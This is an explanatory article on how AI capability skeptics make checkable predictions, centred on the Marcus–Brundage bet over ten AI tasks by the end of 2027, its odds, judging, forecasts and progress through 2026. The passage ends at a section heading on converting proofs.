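# Public bets and self-graded prediction scorecards by skeptics of AI capability

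## What turns a prediction into a checkable commitment

Some people who doubt fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) have made predictions that others can check. They have bet money against a named opponent, or published lists of dated predictions and graded them periodically. These bets and scorecards are a small part of the argument about how soon machines will match human abilities. They deserve attention mostly because people in that argument rarely make claims that could be shown to be wrong.

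On 30 December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage bet against each other on how many of ten tasks AI would manage by the end of 2027. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, is a long-standing critic of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data that underlies most current AI. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who worked for six years at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, expects AI to keep advancing quickly. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1997 to 2003 and, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes, has started several robotics companies, including iRobot. On 1 January 2018, Brooks (2018) published forecasts that run to 2050 in *My Dated Predictions*, and he has kept a public scorecard of them ever since.

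Marcus and Brooks are capability skeptics, meaning they doubt that AI will soon do what its promoters say it will. A capability skeptic can hold any view on how dangerous AI is. Marcus and his opponent Brundage are fairly close on that question. Marcus worries about rapid progress outrunning work on aligning AI with human values, and Brundage, who expects the rapid progress, thinks somebody should put "brakes" in place. Brooks rejects the word "techno-pessimist" and calls himself a techno-realist.

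A common complaint in these arguments is goalpost shifting, which means changing what counts as success or failure after someone has met the original condition or is about to. People usually accuse skeptics of it, for demanding a harder test just as a machine passes the old one, but enthusiasts can do it too. Shortly before he published his predictions, Brooks remarked on Twitter that humans had last travelled to the Moon and back without AI or machine learning. A widely shared reply said that the spacecraft's tracking relied on Kalman filtering, a method for estimating a position from a series of imperfect measurements. It argued that Kalman filtering is machine learning because it uses Bayesian updating, so the Moon flight had used machine learning. Brooks answered that machine learning means building something from examples that the system keeps and applies to later problems, and a Kalman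 filter keeps nothing. His argument seems stronger, but the two sides could disagree even though they accepted all the same facts about a flight half a century earlier, because "machine learning" was loosely defined.

Changing the test is not always a dodge, though. A program passes the Turing test if people mistake it for a human in conversation. In Scientific American, Marcus reproduced an exchange with Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that had been in the news. Asked how many legs a millipede has, it answered "Just two" and added a joke about Chernobyl mutants. Marcus concluded that the test rewarded evasion, and soon after the publicity he proposed a replacement in which a program would watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it. A critic could fairly call this goalpost shifting, since the new test appeared just after a chatbot had made headlines with the old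 one, but Marcus could fairly reply that the old test had turned out to measure the wrong thing.

Precommitment tries to settle such disputes early by having people state in public, before anyone knows the outcome, what result would count against their view. The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, a lecture he gave at Cambridge in 1953, made this a condition of any real test, saying that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". He was concerned about theories that could explain any outcome. In 1919 he described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who had not seen the child but immediately explained the case in terms of inferiority feelings. Adler justified his confidence by his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that it was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold. Einstein, by contrast, had predicted that stars close to the sun would appear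 slightly displaced, and astronomers at that year's eclipse might have found no displacement.

Few commentators make predictions that can be checked, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) gave a reason in *Edge Master Class 2015*. If pundits don't state conditions, a time frame or a likelihood, nobody can assess their accuracy. He argued that this may be quite rational, because the world is full of surprises and vagueness protects pundits' standing with people who already agree with them.

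### Making one vague claim checkable

Marcus has been arguing since 2014 for something close to the claim that AI will not really understand stories. No event could contradict that claim as worded, because whatever a program does with a story, a doubter can say that this is not *real* understanding. To become a checkable commitment, the claim needs an observable event, a threshold, a date, a judge, a public record and a penalty for being wrong. The first three are the core of what forecasters call resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether a prediction came true.

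A checkable prediction needs an observable event, so "understand" has to be defined as something people can watch a machine do. In *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*, Paritosh and Marcus (2016) suggested giving a program a spy thriller too new to have a study guide online and asking it who leaked the secrets, whether the CIA director was good or evil, and why the protagonist flew to Moscow. If the book were older, the program might look up the answers.

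They also saw that whoever picks the questions can bias the result, so they designed a game to generate them. It has a reader and a judge, who both have the story, and a guesser, who doesn't. In each round the reader or the guesser poses a question, both answer it, and the judge tries to tell which of the unsigned answers came from the reader. The question and answers go on a shared whiteboard, from which the guesser gradually learns the plot. Play stops when further questions no longer help the judge tell the two apart. By then the whiteboard holds roughly what a person would know from having read the story, and the organisers can draw an exam for machines from several such games. Without a test like this, the prediction is what Popper called the soothsayer's trick, a forecast so vague that it can hardly fail.

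To be checkable, a prediction about what AI can answer needs a threshold for success as well as a set of questions. In 2022 Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to read a novel and "reliably" answer questions about its plot, characters and their motivations. "Reliably" could mean nine answers in ten or 999 in a thousand, and human readers make mistakes too. People interpret such words very differently. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a workshop exercise in which participants put a number on a "fair chance" of success, and their answers ran from 15% to 75%.

 

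Marcus and Brundage put a number on one item of their bet, the conversion of published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can verify. Their original wording covered "arbitrary" proofs. After Daniel Litt raised concerns, they added a footnote that narrows the item to 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requires success on all 20. The item on novels still has the word "reliably" and no number.

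A checkable prediction needs **a date**. An undated "AI will not" could mean *never* or *not soon*, and a skeptic who meant the first can retreat to the second when a machine succeeds. An undated "AI will" is worse, because no amount of failure refutes it. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* reproduce Tetlock's description of experts in his studies who would say "Just wait" when their predictions had clearly failed. A year alone can also be ambiguous. If a program first passes the novel test in October 2029, it is unclear whether Marcus was wrong about what AI could do "in 2029". The later bet avoids this problem by specifying "by the end of 2027".

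A prediction needs a named judge to apply its criteria, or the job falls to whoever cares to take it. The user who set up *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a question on the prediction-market site Manifold about Marcus's 2029 list, planned to settle it by some sort of "general consensus". The user conceded that this was not well defined and declined to bet for that reason. A good judge can make up for loose wording, which is presumably why Marcus and Brundage gave their panel broad discretion. But that discretion means neither bettor can be sure in advance how the panel will read a word like "reliably".

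Readers need a public record that preserves a prediction's original wording and shows any later change. In a 2022 letter, Marcus offered to concede if AI beat at least three of five predictions. In June 2024 he added that a single system would have to do it, because three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". That may well be what he meant from the start, but the addition makes the challenge harder to win. Readers can weigh it only because he italicized and dated it. In 2018 Brooks pointed out a further safeguard, which was that copies of his predictions would remain elsewhere online, outside his control.

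A prediction is a stronger commitment when the person making it loses something by being wrong. Brooks complained that pundits, himself included, could spout off about technology with "no responsibility for being right or wrong". A money stake is the obvious remedy, but it is often a weaker penalty than it looks. Marcus and Brundage each pledged to donate their stake whoever wins, so the loser pays nothing extra and gives up only the choice of charity. The remaining penalty is mostly embarrassment, which may matter more to a public commentator anyway.

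With all six parts in place, the claim about stories might read as follows (the numbers are invented):

> By 31 December 2029, no single AI system will correctly answer 95 of 100 questions about each of ten newly published novels without access to reviews or summaries. Three judges whom my opponent and I have both accepted will set and mark the questions. We will post these terms on a site that neither of us controls. If a system succeeds, I will give $1,000 to a charity of my opponent's choice.

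A skeptic may feel that replacing the question of whether a machine "really" understands with a test misses the point. Paritosh and Marcus argued that an adequate general AI would need human-level comprehension, which makes passing the test a necessary condition but leaves open whether it is a sufficient one. A skeptic could therefore consistently deny that a machine understands anything even if it passes. That denial is more credible if the skeptic said beforehand how much a pass would prove, as Marcus and Brundage did when they agreed in writing that success on eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

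### Bets, unanswered challenges and scorecards

Skeptics have used three forms of commitment, which differ in who writes the terms, who judges and who pays.

| Form | Who writes the terms | Who judges | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted bet | Both sides | A panel or third party that both accept | The loser, often to charity |
| Unanswered challenge | The challenger | Nobody, unless an opponent accepts | Nobody |
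| Self-graded scorecard | The predictor | The predictor | The predictor, in reputation |

An opponent who accepts a bet has a motive to look for holes in its terms first. Bettors who want more protection can register with Long Bets, a project of the Long Now Foundation that opened in 2002. Wired reported at the time that anyone could answer a grandiose claim with "Would you bet on that?" and that the foundation would keep the terms public for as long as the bet ran. Each side stakes the same amount, at least $200, for a charity of its choice, and Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* notes that even odds are mandatory. The service therefore suits people who disagree about which outcome is more likely, but not people who both think an event is improbable and disagree only about how improbable. The blogger jefftk, in *Long Term Bets*, recommends it mainly to bettors who trust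 each other very little. They get someone to review the terms and resolve disagreements, but they lock up the money for years and give up half of the investment returns.

Marcus's 2022 letter to Elon Musk is an example of an unanswered challenge. Musk had said that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence, by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. Within a week other people had raised the sum, and *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) presented the offer to readers of *Fortune*. Musk had still not replied when Marcus updated his letter. His silence doesn't necessarily show a lack of confidence, since a busy man can ignore a letter for many reasons, and Marcus had no money at risk while the offer went unanswered. Marcus had also invited Musk to agree the ground rules with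 him, but they never had the negotiation that would have exposed gaps in the terms. The terms are still dated predictions, so anyone can check in 2029 whether Marcus was right.

A scorecard needs no opponent, so a skeptic can cover dozens of topics on which nobody would bother to bet. Its weakness is that the person with the most to lose does the grading. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks relaxed one of his terms in the summer of 2026. He had meant taxis that were "really driverless", but he agreed to count services in which a remote human can step in, which makes the prediction easier to refute. He also explains a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but differ underneath from what their promoters had promised. He wants to count his predictions as accurate in those cases. An outside judge might have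 allowed both decisions, or neither. Brooks publishes his reasons next to his grades, and readers can dispute them; his original post drew 90 comments.

Whether skeptics' predictions came true is a separate question from whether committing to them kept the skeptics from reinterpreting them later. A skeptic can lose a bet, pay up and concede the point, or can keep a perfect scorecard by interpreting each prediction generously when its date arrives.

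## The Marcus–Brundage bet: terms, odds and judges

Brundage wins the bet if AI systems can perform at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027; otherwise, Marcus wins. They agreed odds of 10:1, so Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses and Brundage will give $20,000 if he loses, with the winner choosing the charity. The terms look generous to Marcus, and forecasters have mostly expected him to win, although the result depends a lot on a panel of judges.

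### The ten tasks

Marcus and Brundage took the tasks from challenges that Marcus had issued in 2023 and 2024. They left out anything involving physical action, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. They didn't want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. In shortened form, the ten tasks are:

1. **Films.** Watch a new mainstream film without reading reviews, follow its twists, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
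2. **Novels.** Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer similar questions, including ones that go beyond the literal text.
3. **Obituaries.** Write engaging brief biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations, meaning made-up facts.
4. **Video games.** Learn the basics of almost any new game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in its world.
5. **Legal briefs.** Write cogent, persuasive briefs that cite no invented cases.
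6. **Code.** Reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert. Gluing existing libraries together doesn't count.
7. **Books.** Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and non-fiction with little or no human involvement.
8. **Screenplays.** Write Oscar-caliber screenplays, again almost unaided.
9. **Discoveries.** Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, again almost unaided.
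10. **Proofs.** Convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify.

The bettors count four tasks that one might expect of ordinary adults, two that one might expect of human experts, and four that push the limits of the most proficient people. They don't say which task belongs to which group, but the order of the list suggests that they put proofs and the three tasks named after prizes in the hardest group.

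Several of the tasks are loosely worded. A commenter on Marcus and Brundage's announcement objected that 10,000 lines of code could mean almost anything, since a compiler is far harder to write than a copy of a blogging site. The commenter estimated that 10,000 lines of Prolog, a compact language for logic, can express hundreds of times as much as 10,000 lines of Cobol, a wordy language for business software.

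Another reader asked how often a system has to succeed, since one legal brief without invented cases might be a fluke. The worry seems fair, because if a system produces a clean brief only one time in ten, someone who runs it 20 times still has an 88% chance of getting at least one to show the judges (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). The word "reliably" should prevent such cherry-picking in the tasks on novels and code, but the tasks on briefs and obituaries don't include it.

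### Tailoring and cost

Brundage can win without a single system that does everything. The bettors rule out ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring to each task. They reason that nobody expects a person to write an Oscar-caliber screenplay without ever having seen a film, so an AI system can be prepared too. The preparation has to be cheap enough that the result isn't a bespoke system for a single job. This is more lenient than Marcus's 2022 challenge, to which he later added the condition that a single system has to meet it.

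The limit would almost certainly rule out AlphaFold, a specialized program that predicts the structure of proteins, because its developers built it for one problem and with a great deal of human involvement. One reader had suggested that it could satisfy the discovery task, because the team behind it had just won a Nobel Prize. It is much less clear how the judges should treat, say, four systems that each handle two or three tasks.

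A task can also count as done if nobody has built a system to do it, because Marcus and Brundage wanted to measure what was technically feasible at modest cost. They suggested a budget of about $1 million of computing and 10 person-weeks of work for each task. If a working system were required, Brundage might lose a point merely because no company expected to profit from, for example, an AI that laughs at the right moments in films.

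The provision mostly helps Brundage, but it gives the judges an awkward job. Testing all ten tasks at the full budget would cost $10 million in computing alone, more than 450 times the $22,000 at stake, so the bettors are unlikely to pay for it. If no company has tackled a task for its own reasons, the judges will have to estimate whether somebody could have managed it with a few people in a few weeks. Reasonable judges could easily disagree about that, particularly for a task like writing a prize-winning novel.

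### Two clarifications

Marcus and Brundage have clarified two of the tasks since first publishing them. The biographies and obituaries should now match New York Times obituaries in length and quality. This clarifies what "brief" means, but it may also make the task harder, because a competent paragraph could have counted as engaging and brief. A change to the obituary task also deserves some suspicion, since success there looked comparatively close. One reader, still shocked by how often ChatGPT made things up, doubted that AI would manage most of the list but thought it might manage obituaries and legal briefs if something checked its output first.

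The other clarification is the footnote on proofs. Taken literally, "arbitrary" proofs meant that any system could fail because of a single paper it couldn't convert. Published proofs also rely on earlier results, which the system must convert too if nobody has put them into computer-checkable form. After Daniel Litt discussed his concerns with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task, the bettors limited the test to papers that rely only on material in existing libraries of formal mathematics, or that a system can connect to those libraries by reading at most N additional pages.

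This limit makes the task easier, but converting all 20 test papers is still demanding. If a system converts 90% of eligible papers, and its successes are independent of each other, it has only a 12% chance of converting all 20. Even a system that converts 99% would fail almost one time in five.

The repair is also incomplete, because on 27 June 2026 the bettors still listed N as "TBA". The choice of N could decide whether a system passes, since a small N would keep the test close to mathematics that people have already formalized, while a large N could include papers that need a lot of extra groundwork. The bettors also did not specify who will pick the 20 papers.

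Both changes look more like fixes than goalpost shifting. Marcus agreed to make the proof task easier, even though he had the most to gain from an impossible one. The obituary change probably favors him a little, but it clarifies a phrase the judges would have had to interpret anyway. A better criticism is that neither change is dated, so readers can't easily check what AI could do when the bettors made each one.

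### Why eight of ten is a demanding threshold

Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two of the ten tasks. He therefore needs AI to produce Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays or Nobel-caliber discoveries, and if it produces only one of these, it must also succeed at all seven other tasks.

Some observers, including the blogger Scott Alexander, thought Brundage had agreed to a bad deal. In *Links For January 2025*, Alexander (2025) wrote that Brundage had "let Gary off too easily". As Alexander reads him, Marcus says in public that modern AI is mostly hype and does nothing like thinking, yet he can win the bet if AI merely falls short of the best human authors and scientists. Alexander imagined that if AI made a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 but couldn't quite write a Pulitzer-quality book, Marcus might claim victory, even though most people would put such progress at around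 the 95th percentile of speed.

The example isn't quite right, because Brundage could win without the book if AI made the discovery and completed the seven tasks that don't involve prizes. But Alexander's broader complaint seems correct. Even a reader who expected AI to be much smarter than the average human by 2027 told Marcus he had probably got a good deal, since very few people can do prize-winning work.

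A worked example shows how much the three prize-caliber tasks matter. Suppose AI has a 95% chance of managing each of the other seven tasks and a 30% chance of managing each prize-caliber task, and suppose that all ten outcomes are independent. (These numbers are invented, and they are fairly generous to Brundage.) He can reach eight in three ways:

- AI manages all seven of the other tasks (69.8%) and at least one prize-caliber task (65.7%), which gives 45.9%.
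- AI manages exactly six of the seven (25.7%) and at least two prize-caliber tasks (21.6%), which gives 5.6%.
- AI manages exactly five of the seven (4.1%) and all three prize-caliber tasks (2.7%), which gives 0.1%.

Brundage's total chance of winning is therefore about 52%, even though AI is nearly certain to manage any particular one of the seven easier tasks.

The result depends partly on the assumption that the tasks are independent. An AI that can write a great novel can probably write a great screenplay too, so the prize-caliber tasks may well succeed or fail together. The same could be true of the other seven. The table keeps the chance for each task the same and changes only how correlated the outcomes are.

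| Assumption | Brundage's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| All ten tasks are independent | 51.5% |
| The seven other tasks succeed or fail together | 62.4% |
| The three prize-caliber tasks succeed or fail together | 29.9% |
| Both groups do, independently of each other | 28.5% |

Brundage is more likely to win if the seven other tasks tend to succeed or fail together, because he usually needs all of them. His chances are much lower if the same is true of the prize-caliber tasks, because he usually needs only one of those and is more likely to get it when their outcomes are independent.

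The threshold matters even more. One reader offered to join Marcus's side even if Brundage needed only seven or six successes. With ten independent tasks and the same invented numbers, lowering the threshold from eight to seven would raise Brundage's chance of winning from 52% to 88%, and lowering it to six would raise it to 98%. Eight out of ten is also a higher proportion than the three out of five in the offer to Musk that Wadhwa and Marcus publicized.

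### What the odds imply

The break-even probability of a bet is the probability at which it has zero expected gain. If Brundage's chance of winning is *p*, he gains $2,000 with probability *p* and loses $20,000 with probability 1 − *p*. His expected gain is

2,000*p* − 20,000(1 − *p*),

which is zero when *p* = 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. If he cares only about the money, he should accept the bet only if he thinks he is at least that likely to win.

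The eight-of-ten threshold makes this a very high bar. In the worked example with independent tasks, a 52% chance of winning would cost Brundage about $8,700 on average. To raise that chance to 91%, with the other seven tasks still at 95% each, he would need about a 73% chance on each of the three prize-caliber tasks. Even if AI were certain to manage the other seven, he would need about 55% on each of the three.

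Marcus's acceptance tells us much less about what he believes. He comes out ahead on average as long as Brundage's chance of winning is below 91%, so he could have thought Brundage had, say, an 80% chance and still have been wise to take the bet. The two men added a note explaining that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, not a lack of confidence on Marcus's part, and advising readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

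Marcus gave a better indication of his views in a separate forecast. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. This is a little safer than making the same prediction under the bet's terms, which let Brundage combine successes from more than one system. Still, it suggests that Marcus thought AI was a long way from solving eight.

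Because both men will donate their stakes whoever wins, each has less at risk than the full amount. Suppose each thinks a dollar given to the other's charity does as much good as 75 cents given to his own. Brundage then loses $5,000 worth of good if his $20,000 goes to Marcus's charity, and gains $500 worth if Marcus's $2,000 goes to his. The ratio is still 10:1, so his break-even probability is still 91%. Any other discount would also leave the ratio unchanged, unless the two men were indifferent between the charities, in which case no money would effectively be at stake.

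The 91% figure leaves out reputation, which probably matters more to both men than the donations. Suppose Brundage would value a public win at $5,000 and dislike a public loss equally. With these amounts added to the discounted stakes, he would be risking $10,000 to gain $5,500, and his break-even probability would fall to about 65%. Someone who mainly wants to test his views in public could reasonably accept these odds with less confidence than he would need if only the money mattered. Brundage's acceptance is good evidence that he was confident, but it doesn't show that he put his chance at 91%.

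### What forecasters expected

Forecasters gave Brundage much worse odds than he gave himself. By 6 January 2025, a week after the announcement, 54 people had answered the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts. Their combined forecast gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%. Brundage had agreed to risk $20,000 to win Marcus's $2,000, but with a 17% chance of winning, any stake above about $410 would lose money on average.

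General doubt about AI probably doesn't explain this. At the same time, Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 99% chance of being able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, and a 90% chance of being able to convert arbitrary proofs by then. The deadline for those questions was two years later than the bet's, and the forecasters may not have been the same people. But the gap suggests that they expected AI to manage the more ordinary tasks fairly soon and doubted it would reach eight of ten by the end of 2027.

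Forecasters still favored Marcus in June 2026. Daniel Reeves's Manifold market on whether Brundage will win stood at 25% on 10 June, with 120 traders. That is higher than the 17% on Metaculus, but the difference deserves little weight because the two sites have different users and combine their forecasts differently. Reeves's market also started from earlier versions of the terms and had to be updated when the bettors published the final ones.

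Manifold traders have also bet on an intermediate milestone, whether some AI would solve more than four of the bet's tasks during 2025. On 13 September 2025 they put the chance at 28%, so they leaned toward Marcus's side.

All of these forecasts combine two uncertainties, because Brundage wins only if AI performs the tasks and the judges agree that it has.

### The judges

Marcus and Brundage had not publicly named any judges as of 27 June 2026, almost exactly halfway through the bet's term. They had agreed only to choose the panel together and give it broad discretion. The judges can consult anyone and take months to decide, so the result may not arrive until well into 2028. They can also give an opinion on how general the successful systems are.

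The judges will need that discretion, because even people who know a film well can disagree about it. A reader described a long argument about how much of a Nazi sympathizer viewers are meant to think the Baroness is in *The Sound of Music*. Several of the people arguing had seen the film more than five times and still couldn't settle it. The same reader noted that viewers also disagree about whether the killer Anton Chigurh murders Llewelyn Moss's wife near the end of *No Country for Old Men*. One of the two bettors replied that he was not a judge, but that in such cases he would consider "hard to say" a great answer if it came with considerations on each side.

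Another reader immediately disagreed, arguing that Chigurh must have killed her because he checks the soles of his shoes as he leaves the house, presumably for blood. An AI that missed this, the reader said, was "certainly not AGI". Whether a careful, undecided answer passed would therefore depend on which of these two people judged it.

The prize-caliber tasks are even harder to judge. One reader proposed giving judges unfamiliar books or screenplays, some by AI and some by award-winning humans, and passing the AI if the judges grouped one of its works with the winners. This might work reasonably well, and the panel would be free to adopt it. But it wouldn't help with scientific discoveries, because Nobel committees often wait years to see whether a finding holds up, and the judges expect to have only months. The bettors also left it unclear whether a brilliant novel would be enough for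 the book task, which mentions both fiction and non-fiction.

These gaps make the choice of judges important, and the choice gets harder with time. In early 2025 neither bettor could know which tasks would be close calls, so each had a reason to want sensible, fair judges. By late 2027 both will probably know which tasks are in dispute, and a candidate judge may already have said in public whether some AI novel deserves a prize. Each man can veto any candidate, and the published terms contain no fallback if they can't agree on a panel.

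## How far AI has come on the ten tasks of the bet

By early December 2026, with about a year left in the bet, AI had not clearly done any of the ten tasks as Marcus and Brundage worded them. It had come close enough on six that fair judges could disagree about whether it had done them, and nobody seems to have published convincing evidence for the other four. This is somewhat encouraging for Brundage, because the six include converting proofs and making major discoveries, two of the tasks that looked hardest when he made the bet.

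Marcus gives AI much less credit. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he looked back on 2025 and wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks and that perhaps none had solved any. On 2 September 2026, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) put the number solved at "approximately zero". He said that AI still makes things up and can't write Pulitzer-worthy novels, two weaknesses that bear on the list. But he didn't go through the tasks one by one, and he was writing before the autumn's big mathematical results. Brundage does not seem to have published his own assessment in 2026.

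A task counts as *met* if published evidence satisfies the agreed wording. It is *arguable* if the verdict depends on how a judge reads a vague word, or on whether success at a similar task is enough. It is *not shown* if the evidence is missing or clearly falls short. A task that is not shown may still count for Brundage, because the bet depends on what is feasible at modest cost.

### Novels and films

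Answering questions about new novels is probably the easiest of the ten tasks for current AI. Several models can take in an entire novel at once, and *2025 in AI predictions* says that AI could perhaps already do this task by the end of 2025. The agreed wording also helps Brundage, because AI has to go beyond the literal text only "in ways that would be clear to ordinary people" and doesn't need a literary critic's insight.

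Whether AI can do this task is arguable. Nobody seems to have run the obvious test, which is to give a model several novels on the day they come out, cut off its internet access, and have people who have read the books mark its answers. Even then, the result would depend on what "reliably" means. A model that answers 98% of questions correctly may well do better than most readers, who forget minor characters and misremember who said what. Yet if its mistakes are independent, it has only a 13% chance of answering 100 questions without an error. A judge who compares the model with ordinary readers would probably pass it, but one who thinks a machine has no excuse for getting a fact wrong with the whole text in front of it probably wouldn't.

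Films are harder to assess. Some current models accept video, but nobody seems to have published a test in 2026 that uses a newly released film and covers everything the bettors ask for, including knowing when to laugh.

A developer could try to turn the film task into the novel task by giving the model a transcript with a written description of each scene. Success would then be weaker evidence that the model can understand a film, because someone who writes "she glances at the knife" has already noticed the detail that matters. A written description also loses much of the timing that makes a scene funny.

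Nobody has yet shown that AI can do the film task, but this may be mostly because nobody has tried very hard. A proper test would cost far less than the $1 million of computing that Marcus and Brundage suggested as a budget. Researchers could ask a model to mark when it expects laughter, compare those moments with a recording of a cinema audience, and then question the model about the characters and the twist.

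### Obituaries and legal briefs

AI's tendency to make things up matters most for obituaries and legal briefs, and the bettors set a stricter standard for briefs, which must not cite any invented cases. An obituary must not contain *obvious* hallucinations that lack a basis in reliable sources, so a small error would not necessarily fail the task. The New York Times also prints corrections to its own obituaries.

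AI has become more useful for catching errors. In July 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #176 Part 1*, called Anthropic's model Fable his new trusted fact checker and copy editor. He hadn't found earlier models worth the trouble. One writer's habits are weak evidence, and checking a text is different from writing one. But a developer could have one model draft an obituary and another check it against the sources, and Marcus and Brundage allow that much tailoring.

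Writing quality is probably a bigger obstacle. The obituaries have to be engaging and as good as those in the New York Times. Mowshowitz complained in the same newsletter that AI prose was becoming "increasingly a tough read", and three months later, in *AI #190*, he still thought that AI writing needed work. But obituaries are short and follow well-known conventions, and an interesting life can make up for some flat sentences.

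It is also unclear how much reporting the AI has to do. Newspaper obituaries often draw on interviews with relatives and colleagues. If the judges give the AI a reporter's notes, it only has to write. If it can use only public information, its obituary of a little-known person may be accurate but thin. Whether AI can do the obituary task is arguable, and the answer is likely to depend on what counts as "quality".

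For legal briefs, most of the public evidence concerns failures. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026*, researchers at Stanford have built a benchmark from documented cases of AI hallucination and used it to help track the spread of AI-written text in four US state courts. These hallucination cases show that people have relied on AI output they should have checked. They are much weaker evidence of what the best available system can do, because briefs with invented cases attract more attention than clean ones.

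Invented cases are also among the easiest hallucinations to prevent, because a program can look up every citation in a legal database and reject any that isn't there. It would be much harder to catch a real case cited for something the court never held. The task's wording forbids only invented cases, though a judge might decide that a brief that misrepresents real ones isn't "cogent".

A panel would have to read a great many briefs to determine how dependable a system is. A system that invents a case in 1% of its briefs has a 90% chance of producing ten in a row without an invented case, and ten long briefs is a lot for a panel to read. Lawyers who used that system for 100,000 briefs would file about 1,000 with invented cases. Even so, a panel could reasonably pass the system, since Marcus and Brundage didn't write "reliably" into this task. One could argue that AI can now do the brief task,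 although nobody seems to have published a 2026 comparison showing that AI briefs are as persuasive as good lawyers' briefs.

### New video games

Brundage needs AI that can pick up "almost any" new game within a few hours and then solve unfamiliar puzzles in it. Each published test covers part of this.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes closest to testing whether AI can learn something unfamiliar. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and manages the information it carries forward. *OpenAI's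 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) uses the 62.7% score for comparison with other models, because the harness behind the 99.9% score uses features that OpenAI designed.

The higher score seems more relevant to the bet, because the bettors allow some tailoring to each task. A system probably couldn't score 99.9% without learning unfamiliar games quickly and solving original puzzles in them. But these are simple games built for a test. They don't require quick reflexes, and they are much smaller than a commercial game with dozens of hours of story, maps and menus.

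AI has also finished some commercial games. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model, beat Pokémon Red in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June Fable beat Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. The blog's author thought this was close to the time a typical ten-year-old would need, and argued that Claude learns the game with less computation than the child. On the author's rough figures, a child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, while a frontier model uses about 4 × 10¹¹ for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. But Marcus and Brundage set their limit in hours, not in computation.

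Fifty hours is more than "a few", although finishing a game also takes far more than mastering its basics. Neither game is new, which is a more serious problem. Pokémon Red came out in the 1990s and FireRed is a remake of it, so the models' training data almost certainly included guides to both.

The same blog describes a harder test in Slay the Spire, a card game that changes with every attempt. AI agents won 6 of 10 attempts at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one, even though their harness was heavily optimized for the game. A judge could count six wins in ten as mastery of the basics, or object that the bettors had only modest tailoring in mind.

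Whether AI can do the game task is arguable, because the task covers "almost any" game. The small new games in ARC-AGI-3 and a large old game like Pokémon don't span that range. Nobody seems to have shown one system learning a wide range of newly released commercial games, including fast ones, in an afternoon.

### Ten thousand lines of bug-free code

In July 2026 AI translated Bun, a large program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. Mowshowitz described a porting job that month, apparently this one, that used about $165,000 worth of Claude and would otherwise have taken three years of top-level work. The result is impressive, and it cost about a sixth of the suggested computing budget, but it doesn't meet the wording of the task.

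The AI is supposed to start from a plain description or a non-expert's requests, but for this port it started from a working program. Existing code specifies what the new program should do in far more detail than a plain description would, and a developer can run both versions to look for differences. An engineer also supervised the work.

A smaller project fits the wording better. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, asked Fable for a program that generates fantasy kingdoms with trade routes, wars, royal lineages and occasional dragons. They worked out a plan together, and then Fable wrote the program. When Mollick heard that it didn't work well on phones, he told Fable, which fixed that problem and another with Mac trackpads. This is the kind of exchange the bettors had in mind, but the first version had bugs, and Mollick didn't say how many lines of code it contained.

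"Reliably" is a demanding standard. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was tested on a collection of 19 programming tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. It solved 14 at least some of the time but only four consistently. Later models are probably better, but progress on difficult problems doesn't always make a model more dependable. In early December, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* described GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest frontier model, as more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

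"Bug-free" may be an even higher bar, because hardly any human team reliably writes 10,000 lines without a bug. The judges might relax it to mean, say, that professional testers find nothing wrong in a week, but Marcus is unlikely to offer a generous reading. In November, *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) suggested that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code had caused a massive Microsoft outage, though that suspicion isn't evidence about the best systems. AI has not been shown to do the code task, even on a fairly relaxed reading of "bug-free".

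### Converting published proofs

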